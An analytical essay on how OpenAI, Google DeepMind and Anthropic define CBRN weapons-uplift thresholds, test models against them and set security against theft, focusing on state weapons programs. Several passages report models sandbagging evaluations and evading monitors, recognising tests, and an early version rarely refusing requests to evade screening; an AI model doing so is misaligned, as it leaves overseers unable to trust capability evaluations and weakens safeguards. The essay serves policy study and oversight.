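The novelty condition does not exclude every state program. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale, with that actor or "for that cost", so a poor country that could suddenly afford a weapons program would qualify. Measurement is a bigger obstacle than novelty, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can run its tests on a foreign weapons program. This may be the real reason for the omission, though OpenAI gave it only for nuclear weapons, and only in part.

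States do appear in more recent documents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's High threshold as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and its Critical threshold as an expert pursuing a novel one. The card's safeguards section, a public summary of an internal report, lists the actors OpenAI considers when it looks for the main obstacles to making a weapon, including "state programs" alongside non-state groups and insiders. OpenAI therefore seems to consider states when it decides how to protect a model, but a state program working on a known pathogen still falls between the two thresholds.

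The gap matters less in practice than it seems to, at least for what users can get from a model, because a model that greatly helps experts with known agents will probably help novices too. It would then already be at High, and the safeguards High requires apply to government scientists as much as to students. But OpenAI has no further step between High and Critical for a model that is much more useful to governments than to novices.

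### Experts in the Frontier Governance Framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, sorts CBRN capabilities into its own three tiers.

A model in Tier 1 has little advantage over public information and search engines, or it "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". Tier 2 repeats the wording of High almost exactly, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical. Tier 1 therefore combines the beta's Low and Medium levels, restoring a level that includes help for experts with known threats.

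An experienced team might find a Tier 1 model very useful. OpenAI's examples include models that give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and that detect and fix common problems without being asked. Whether Tier 1 has an upper limit depends on what "minor" modifies. If it applies only to "uplift", a model that lowered the barriers for experts by any amount would still be in Tier 1. If it also applies to the lowering of barriers, a model that gave experts major help with a known agent would be in no tier.

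OpenAI's description of the whole category is broader than its tiers. It covers models significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors "or significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" when someone designs, makes or uses these weapons. A state program that used a model to build a larger or more reliable arsenal would increase the potential impact, even though it had already overcome the barriers. The three tiers cover that increase only if the weapon is new or the model works alone.

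The document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries. But OpenAI copied the document's two upper capability tiers from the Preparedness Framework without lowering them to match.

OpenAI does not name states or any other specific kind of organization as recipients of weapons help here. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it repeats its argument about classified information and promises to continue developing threat models. Despite the name of the category, Tier 2 mentions only biological and chemical threats, and Tier 3 has no nuclear or radiological example.

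### From the first High model to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI published version 2, it wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. In June 2025 it forecast that its next models would reach the High level in biology.

Within a month, on July 17, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the new product as High in the biological and chemical category and apply the corresponding safeguards. ChatGPT agent could research a topic at length, use a web browser and run code. OpenAI made the decision as a precaution. It explained in the governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

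OpenAI does not appear to have placed any model at Critical for biology since then. It gave its first Critical rating in any category to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for cybersecurity. Its next major release was GPT-6.2, on November 17, in two versions called Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the determination that both versions reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

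OpenAI's leading models kept the same biological rating for sixteen months while their general abilities improved greatly. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High because it could not rule out that the model might help a novice. A model that falls just short of enabling an expert to design a new pathogen would also be rated High. The rating is therefore little help in judging how useful a model would be to a weapons program, and anyone who wants to know that has to look at the tests.

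### Tests for the Critical level

Under version 2, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model and sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order what it calls deep dives, which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI has since cautioned that some of its tests, like most of Anthropic's for CBRN-4, can only rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

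OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities, and a third on additional tests included for information only. Mowshowitz reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical.

Some of the additional tests are more interesting than their status suggests, because they measure abilities close to those that define the Critical level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. A scientist who could do this well would waste far less time in the laboratory. Because the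 results were unpublished, the model could not have memorized them. With just 21 results, however, only a large difference between two models would be convincing.

EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new computational methods for problems in biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It says scientific creativity could be "a gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research" that are difficult to anticipate. The benchmark is a sensible way to study whether a model could help an expert make something new, without asking the model to design anything dangerous. But the ability to invent prediction methods may have little to do with the ability to invent pathogens.

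The third test, by Sequitur Research, concerns the other route to Critical, in which the model works without human intervention. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design two levels of checks on its initial findings. Work is more likely to fail in a real laboratory than in a simulated one. But Critical's definition refers to the "engineering and/or synthesis cycle", so a model might meet it by completing only the engineering or only the synthesis.

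OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory, so they presumably had little influence on the decision.

OpenAI also sells a model for professional biologists. The table of contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests. Judging by their titles, four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risks, and the other four cover predicting how proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave. The prediction tests seem to measure skills closer to those an expert would need to develop a new agent. OpenAI is right to run them on this model in particular, because a tool designed for experts could approach the Critical level before a general one does.

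Some outside evidence supports the rating of GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment that ran from October 26 to November 13, four days before the release. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable, but with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". This comparison is reassuring only if the earlier models were well below Critical, because it shows that GPT-6.2 is about as close to that level as they were. Anthropic had the same difficulty in 2025, when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7.

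SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. An early version of the model, running without the separate filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

A more basic problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on evaluations, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing, though in tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz raises sandbagging when discussing the biology results, but says he does so more out of general worry than because of the scores. Under version 2, OpenAI is supposed to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging,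 or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

Sandbagging is a particular problem when evaluators rule out a capability, because they rely on low scores to do so. SecureBio's result helps somewhat, but a model can also sandbag an outside tester's evaluation.

The decision about cybersecurity shows that Critical is much easier to recognize in that field. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into widely used software and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it compromised a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. OpenAI could watch this happen and then report the flaws to the software's maintainers.

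Nobody can responsibly do the equivalent in biology, because it would mean asking a model to develop a new pathogen and finding out whether it worked. Evidence that a model has reached Critical in biology will always be more indirect. OpenAI might wait too long for proof, or it might act on weaker evidence, as it did with ChatGPT agent. There is some reason to hope OpenAI will be cautious, because it put GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity even though Irregular, an outside testing company, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

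### Whether Critical is too high

Critics have said since the beginning that the Critical level is too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz praised the beta as better than he had expected but wrote that the "Critical thresholds seem too high", adding that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". He was commenting on the whole framework, and worried that a model could do irreversible damage before anyone had decided it was at Critical.

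OpenAI does not seem to have answered him directly, but its rules contain a partial answer. Both versions require OpenAI to act when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, before the model does. If the forecasts are good, a high threshold is less dangerous than it looks. But they have to be very good, because a company that fails to predict Critical capability may discover it only in a finished model.

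A defender could also point to the consequences of reaching Critical. In version 2, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards and security. A company will be reluctant to set such a rule at a level it expects to reach next year, and if it did, it might be tempted to explain away evidence that a model had reached it.

But OpenAI later reached Critical in cybersecurity without a long halt. It strengthened its safeguards, paused the work that did not yet comply with them, and released GPT-6 Astra. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. If biology follows the same pattern, reaching Critical would be much less disruptive than the rule suggests, and the case for setting the threshold so high would be weaker.

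Between the two versions, OpenAI also made Critical easier to reach for cybersecurity and harder to reach for biology. For cybersecurity, one route in the beta required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new cybersecurity threshold "extremely high". A model reached it about seventeen months later. For biology, OpenAI raised the threshold by removing the clause about known threats that anyone could create.

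The post does not make the same complaint about Critical in biology, and it describes biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for at least some models. It objects that High is vague, because it is unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, which would be very different models. Version 2 does not specify which is meant, and the governance framework uses the same wording a year later.

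The same question makes it hard to judge whether the Critical threshold is too high. If "an expert" means any competent biologist with a doctorate, a model has to provide most of the knowledge needed to develop a new pathogen, and the threshold is very high. If it means the most capable specialist in the world, who could nearly do this without help, a much weaker model would meet the threshold. Anthropic dealt with this in May 2026 by describing the specialist that a model would have to replace and the team that would use it, while OpenAI has left the question to the Safety Advisory Group.

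This may be why even Mowshowitz, a close reader of the system cards, finds the biology rating hard to check. In November, he doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved Critical in biology but was "not so confident" that it didn't. He added that he would be more worried if the models weren't already at Critical for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating brings stronger security and more monitoring for the whole model, which would make the model harder for a state to steal, but it does not require OpenAI to be stricter about which biology questions the model answers.

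## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels for weapons uplift

For less than nine months, Google DeepMind had a separate level for models that could help experts create new biological threats. It dropped that level in February 2025 and does not appear to have published a reason. Its current weapons levels classify the people a model might help by their resources instead of their skill, and include only those with up to "medium" resources, so they might cover a poor government's weapons program but would not cover a rich one's. The company found that its leading models of late 2025 and early 2026 were below its critical level for weapons, although it had at first been unable to rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that level.

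### Amateurs and experts in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set two critical capability levels (CCLs) for weapons, both in biology. A model reached the amateur level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, increasing that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means. It reached the expert level if it could significantly enable someone with a doctorate or more to develop novel biological threats that could lead to "an incident of high severity".

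Google DeepMind set the amateur level because many known threats are out of reach for non-experts, who don't know how much harm each could do or how to obtain and misuse it. A model that supplied this knowledge could make society much more vulnerable to attacks by "malicious amateurs". The company set the expert level because very few biological agents can cause exceptional harm. If experts learned to enhance those agents, or discovered others as harmful, a very severe attack or accident would become more likely.

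The second reason, like Anthropic's 2026 explanation of its threshold for novel weapons, is about the weapon and applies to anyone who might make it. It also suggests that "novel" included enhanced versions of known agents. The mention of accidents fits a government laboratory rather well, since one could release by mistake something its government never meant to use.

Scientists in state programs usually have doctorates, so the expert level covered any government, whatever its budget, that used a model to create a new agent. It left out governments that used a model to work faster on a known agent, because only the amateur level covered known threats. OpenAI's framework has had the same gap since April 2025.

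Google DeepMind numbered both of its levels 1 and did not rank them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI placed their thresholds for experts above those for novices. Google DeepMind had described several grades of security and of limits on use but had not yet matched them to particular capabilities, so its safeguards do not show which kind of help it considered worse. It expected to add higher levels as models approached the existing ones. It already tested models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and described these risks as candidates for later inclusion.

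### One level for all four kinds of weapon

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced both biological levels with a single level, CBRN uplift 1, which also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", meaning laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses. The help also had to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. A footnote gives a self-replicating agent as a possible cause of such an event, and defines the increase relative to what the same actor could do without generative AI.

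The change from skill to resources widened the weapons levels in some cases and narrowed them in others. Under version 1.0, a biologist with a doctorate and hardly any money was an expert, so a model's help counted only if it led to something new. Under version 2.0, the same biologist was a low-resourced actor, and help with a known agent counted too. But a well-funded team of experts designing a new agent, who would have met the old expert level, no longer fitted any weapons level.

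Google DeepMind explained some of its other deletions in footnotes to version 2.0. One gives the reason for removing the category for misuse of autonomous models, and another explains why the company replaced its graded limits on use with one process. Neither mentions the expert level. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the new version, lists three main changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for limiting misuse, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It does not mention the new weapons level. The framework says the company had updated its levels and "underlying threat models", so new analysis may have led to the expert level's deletion, but the company did not describe what that analysis found.

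Google DeepMind may have considered the expert level redundant. A general-purpose model that can help an expert create a new pathogen can almost certainly help an amateur with a known one. Such a model would already be at the remaining level, and version 2.0 prescribed the same process for limiting misuse at every CCL. This would be a sensible reason to simplify the framework, but it has two weaknesses. A model trained specially for biology might be useful to experts long before it could guide an amateur. Limits on use that stop an amateur also may not stop a well-funded team that can spend months looking for ways around them.

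### Expected harm in version 3.0

Version 3.0, from September 2025, reworded almost all of the level's definition. A model now reached the level if its help to "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of "reference scenarios" would add to the harm expected "at severe scale". Google DeepMind kept the comparison with a world without generative AI.

Adding medium-resourced actors made the level easier to reach. So did removing the reference to protocols, since any kind of uplift could now count. The new description of harm probably made the level harder to reach. Version 2.0 required only that an actor become substantially more able to cause mass casualties, whereas expected harm also depends on how likely an attack is. If a model raised the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1% to 2%, expected deaths would rise by 1,000. A company could accept that a model made some people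 more capable and still conclude that it added little expected harm, because few of them would try or succeed.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that most needed rigorous governance. In November, the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) added that the new method assessed additional real-world harm more directly, whereas the old one had looked mainly at a model's capability in isolation. These reasons account for the new description of harm, but neither document explains why the company changed "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced".

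Most companies chose capability thresholds because nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of an attack, but Google DeepMind has partly returned to estimating likelihood. It calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical evidence, but thinks they indicate rough magnitude and help it decide which scenarios matter most. That seems a fair way to set priorities, though using the estimates to decide whether a model has reached a threshold leaves a lot to the company's judgment.

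### The tracked capability level

Google DeepMind kept the wording of the CCL in version 3.1, published in April 2026, and added a tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN below it. A model reaches the TCL if it gives the same low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in a "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". In an update to their earlier post, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new levels would help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

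A TCL marks a smaller kind of harm than a CCL, which may be worth preventing even if no model ever reaches the CCL. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the resulting process as "proportionate" to these lower risks. The company also uses alert thresholds, which differ from TCLs in that they warn when a model is close enough to a CCL that a successor might reach it before the next full round of tests.

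| Version and level | Who receives the help | Threats covered | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, amateur | A non-expert | Known biological threats | Severe harm |
| 1.0, expert | Someone with a doctorate or more | Novel biological threats | An incident of high severity |
| 2.0 | A low-resourced actor | All CBRN | A mass casualty event |
| 3.0 and 3.1, CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | All CBRN | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
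| 3.1, TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | All CBRN | Significant but not severe |

A threshold for advanced state programs would sit above the existing critical level for weapons, whereas the TCL sits below it. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 listed higher levels within existing categories as possible future work. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that list, though they say the levels will evolve. The critical level for weapons is still called "level 1", and no version has had a level 2.

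Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. It was at the top of Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July, and the company still assessed models against both CCLs and TCLs in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon.

### Whether a state program counts

None of the four versions mentions states in its weapons levels. Whether the current levels cover uplift to state programs therefore depends on what is meant by a low to medium resourced actor, a reference scenario and severe harm. Google DeepMind added a glossary in version 3.1 but did not define any of these terms in it.

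The most important term for state programs is "low to medium resourced". Anthropic's 2025 policy and the Frontier Model Forum's brief both described some state programs as moderately resourced. If "medium" has a similar meaning here, a government program with a modest budget would be covered. The wording does not restrict the level to private groups.

Other passages suggest that the company was not thinking of governments. It based its recommended security level on the assumption that the actors who gain the most uplift are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. That would be an odd assumption about a government, since most states with secret weapons programs also have intelligence services. The framework does mention states in the row on cyberattacks, where it calls them "well-resourced state actors".

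The cyber CCL, by contrast, applies regardless of an actor's resources. A model reaches it by giving anyone enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Helping a rich government's hackers therefore counts toward the cyber CCL, although helping its weapons scientists does not count toward the CBRN one. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, most of the threats Google DeepMind considered for automated AI research also involve well-resourced actors, including the threat of geopolitical destabilization. The company seems to have chosen to limit actors' resources specifically for CBRN.

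The closest thing to a reason for that choice is the remark that low to medium resourced actors would probably experience the most uplift. This is plausible, since a rich program already has much of what a model could offer. But the actors who gain the most uplift may not add the most expected harm. A small improvement to a program that can already produce weapons in quantity might matter more than a large improvement to a group that will probably fail anyway. On the other hand, governments may be less likely than terrorists to use such weapons, which would reduce the expected harm. Expected harm is a good measure here, but the limit on resources excludes rich programs before anyone can compare the cases.

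The reference scenarios might settle some borderline cases, but the company has not included them in the framework. It developed its weapons scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgment. One of them may involve a moderately funded state program. If none does, a model could help such a program a great deal without providing uplift "in reference scenarios".

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not define severe harm with a number. The boundary between its two weapons levels depends entirely on whether harm is "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell which level a given scenario belongs to.

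A state program may fall under the current CCL if it has no more than medium resources, it appears in a reference scenario, and the model's help adds enough expected harm. The CCL does not require a new agent, so a modest program's work on a known agent could in principle count. In that respect, the CCL covers state programs more readily than OpenAI's Critical level does.

Neither level covers a wealthy state program. When deciding on releases under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind treats the risk of a model that reaches no level as acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. That conclusion is reasonable for the actors in the definition, but it doesn't follow for a wealthy government, which might need only help that is useless to everyone else.

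Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies whose current weapons levels cover nuclear weapons, but this also matters less than it seems to. The level applies to actors with low to medium resources, who are very unlikely to build a nuclear weapon, and leaves out most of the governments that could.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

The company's testing depends on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a CCL, the company assumes no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL itself. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions of the framework don't include these intervals.

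Google DeepMind's early reports were less detailed than Anthropic's. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the detail of CBRN test reporting "moderate" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "high" for Claude Opus 4.

The company's most serious warning about weapons in that period came from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached the alert threshold for CBRN. At first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL. The Google DeepMind report on Gemini 3 Pro states that later analysis confirmed it had not, but does not describe that analysis.

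Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, received a much fuller assessment under version 3.0 of the framework. Google DeepMind ran the complete set of tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and a few more on the final one.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Three outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry | Better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, but no significant change on virology troubleshooting |
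| Open-ended questions | Scenarios with different actors, resources and intended harm | Accurate answers with little novelty and too little detail for the actors in the CCL |
| Expert red-teaming | Experts sought help at each stage of a scenario and compared it with what the web offers | Minimal uplift in all four domains |
| Outside chemical and biological testing | Red-teaming based on scenarios | Some time saved for technically trained users, but little or negative value for others |
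| Outside radiological and nuclear testing | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four grades |

The company also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Novices worked on physical laboratory tasks using either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. This is probably the most realistic evidence in the report, because written tests can't measure practical laboratory skill. But the trial used an older model, and its participants resemble the amateurs described in version 1.0. The report describes no equivalent trial with experts.

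Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. The model gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information, but its instructions were generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to make low- to medium-resourced actors much more capable.

Most of the uplift the company found was faster work. The outside testers found that this benefit went to people with technical training, while less trained users sometimes did worse with the model. A state program's scientists have that training and could fill in many of the details the model left out. The company could reasonably dismiss time savings when judging the danger from a small group with little expertise, but the finding is less reassuring about an expert program that mainly wants to finish sooner.

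The red-teaming suggests that the time savings in biology, chemistry and radiology came mainly from efficient summaries of public information, which would do little to shorten laboratory work. The nuclear answers were accurate and actionable, but they also added little to what was on the web, and a government with its own specialists probably knows more than is published there.

### A newer model below the alert threshold

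Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons under version 2.0 of the framework, but Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach it under version 3.0. Gemini 3 Pro was no weaker on the biology benchmarks, beating Deep Think on part of LAB-Bench and doing about as well on virology. The company had most likely changed the threshold, as its report indicates by calling the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

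The sequence resembles Anthropic's in May 2026, when it rewrote its weapons threshold shortly before a model came close to the old one. Both companies found their earlier wording too broad just as their models began to meet it or nearly did. Google DeepMind has a decent defense, since it says Deep Think was below the CCL after all, and the laboratory trial gave it some real-world evidence that benchmarks could not. It also kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the new threshold did not lead to a release without them.

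The report does not give the condition for either the old or the new CBRN alert threshold, so nobody outside the company can check how much the threshold changed. The company also does not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert. For cybersecurity, by contrast, it reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in another, and that this met the alert threshold.

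In February 2026 the company tested the next model, mainly in a mode that reasons at greater length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that this model also stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, but the finding was slightly more worrying than in November. The company dropped the earlier qualifier "occasionally" and described the model's information as "highly accurate and actionable", though still without sufficiently novel or complete instructions "for critical stages". This suggests that the model had become useful over more of the process, but the card gives no weapons-test scores that would show by how much.

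### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Argon followed in autumn 2026. Google at first withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate CBRN assessments for the CCL (about five pages) and the TCL (about one page). It also covers outside testing and the possibility that the model recognized the tests or deliberately did badly on them, a topic missing from the CBRN part of the Gemini 3 Pro report.

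Both levels concern actors with low to medium resources, so neither assessment can show how useful Argon would be to a wealthy state program. Such a program might gain little from a model that reached the CCL, or might save time by using one that fell below the TCL.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected cybersecurity defenders would have access at first, while the company gathered feedback and improved its safeguards. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

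Google DeepMind may have tested Carbon for weapons uplift despite the missing card. But version 3.1 allows the company to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. The company has not said whether it used this exception for Carbon. A general release would not qualify, so Carbon would then need a full assessment unless the company treated it as a version of Argon with no important new capabilities.

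## Safeguards required at each tier and protection against theft by states

None of the three companies has published a standard for weapons capabilities that commits it to preventing a determined state from stealing the model. Anthropic came closest in 2025, when it expected that models reaching its threshold for state programs would need security against theft by states, but it replaced the policy before writing that standard.

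### The RAND security levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe security using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to a type of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of the most capable hacking organizations, which are mostly states, and SL5 their top-priority operations. A leading state that made stealing a model a top priority might therefore still succeed against a developer at SL4.

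RAND also lists concrete measures for each level. Google DeepMind adopts the levels' goals but not the measures, and points out that RAND did not intend the list as a complete standard. Two companies that cite the same level may therefore have rather different protections.

### What each framework requires

The table covers Anthropic's last policy of 2025 and the newest framework from each company. For Anthropic's 2026 policy, it separates the company's own plan from its recommendation to the industry.

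| Framework and tier | Against misuse | Against theft of weights | Attackers the security should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-3 | ASL-3: withstand persistent attempts at misuse | ASL-3 | Non-state groups, untargeted state hacking, and employees without access to systems that process the weights |
| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-4 | ASL-4, unwritten | ASL-4, unwritten | States |
| Anthropic 3.4, known weapons, company plan | ASL-3 or better | ASL-3 or better | Not named |
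| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons, company plan | At least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Not named |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons, industry recommendation | Even well-resourced actors unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably | Roughly SL4 | The strongest plausible actors not bound by a credible safety regime |
| OpenAI, High | Refusals, monitoring or restricted access, before release | A list of security practices, with no RAND level | "External and internal adversaries" |
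| OpenAI, Critical | Unspecified | Unspecified | Malicious insiders and outsiders, and the model itself |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Safeguards and a safety case, before release | SL2+ | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Safeguards and a risk assessment, before release | No recommended level | Not named |

The companies use similar methods to prevent misuse, including fixing jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show by red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. OpenAI can argue that users can't extract the capability, that its monitors will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy.

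The last of these arguments is harder to apply to a state. OpenAI's examples of how to establish trust include identity checks and existing customer relationships, but a government could employ its weapons scientists at a real university or company, so the identities and credentials a model provider checked would be genuine.

### Why version 2.2 excluded some insiders

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5-10% of its employees. The attackers it had to stop included organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. It did not have to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic, because Anthropic assumed the model would not help such states much.

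That exemption depended on the rule-out for CBRN-4. Growing doubt about the rule-out should have made Anthropic less confident that its security standard could safely exclude theft by states.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy expanded the group of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. ASL-3 security still had to protect against other employees, who are the least able to steal the weights.

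Anthropic explained that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic concluded that these employees did not significantly affect the risk. For its lower threshold on automated AI research, it worried mainly about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stolen weights.

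This argument is fairly good for novices, though an insider who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards at once. It would be poor for states, because a weapons program needs only one copy of the weights, and one compromised employee may be enough to provide it. Anthropic could hardly have kept the exclusion in an ASL-4 standard designed for CBRN-4.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". This appears in the table row on the higher threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had given a list of attackers, a staffing estimate and required measures for ASL-3, but it gave none of these for ASL-4.

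### Anthropic's plan and its advice to others

In the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, covering the most likely routes to novel weapons. It will also identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Anthropic could go well beyond the ASL-3 minimum, but it could also carry out this plan with security that was not designed to stop a state.

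Its recommendation to the industry is far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model would make threat actors significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible regime that enforces Anthropic's recommendations, so a state that joined such a regime might not count as one of those attackers.

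For known weapons, Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, which calls only for precautions against opportunistic theft. It makes no such statement about its novel-weapons recommendation, which would probably require it to withstand theft attempts by states.

The earlier reason for leaving states out of ASL-3 is also weaker now. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could substantially help well-resourced actors, so a stolen copy could be very valuable to a state program.

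### OpenAI's missing Critical standard

At High, OpenAI requires measures such as encryption, strict limits on access, multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. It cites general security standards such as ISO 27001. OpenAI does not specify how capable an attacker these measures should withstand, so it is unclear from the framework whether they are meant to stop a state.

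*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has decided, and to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. It also says its approach will have to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

OpenAI has since had to develop many of these safeguards for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of model weights. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices in late September.

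The protections for weights would also be useful for a model at Critical in biology. But OpenAI would still need to decide which biologists could use such a model and for what, and its cybersecurity work helps little with that decision.

### Google DeepMind's argument about weak thieves

Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for a model that reaches its critical level for weapons. It acknowledges that theft or a leak could be highly damaging because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build. However, it doubts that the actors who gain the most could attempt a theft at the level of the criminal syndicates in RAND's third class.

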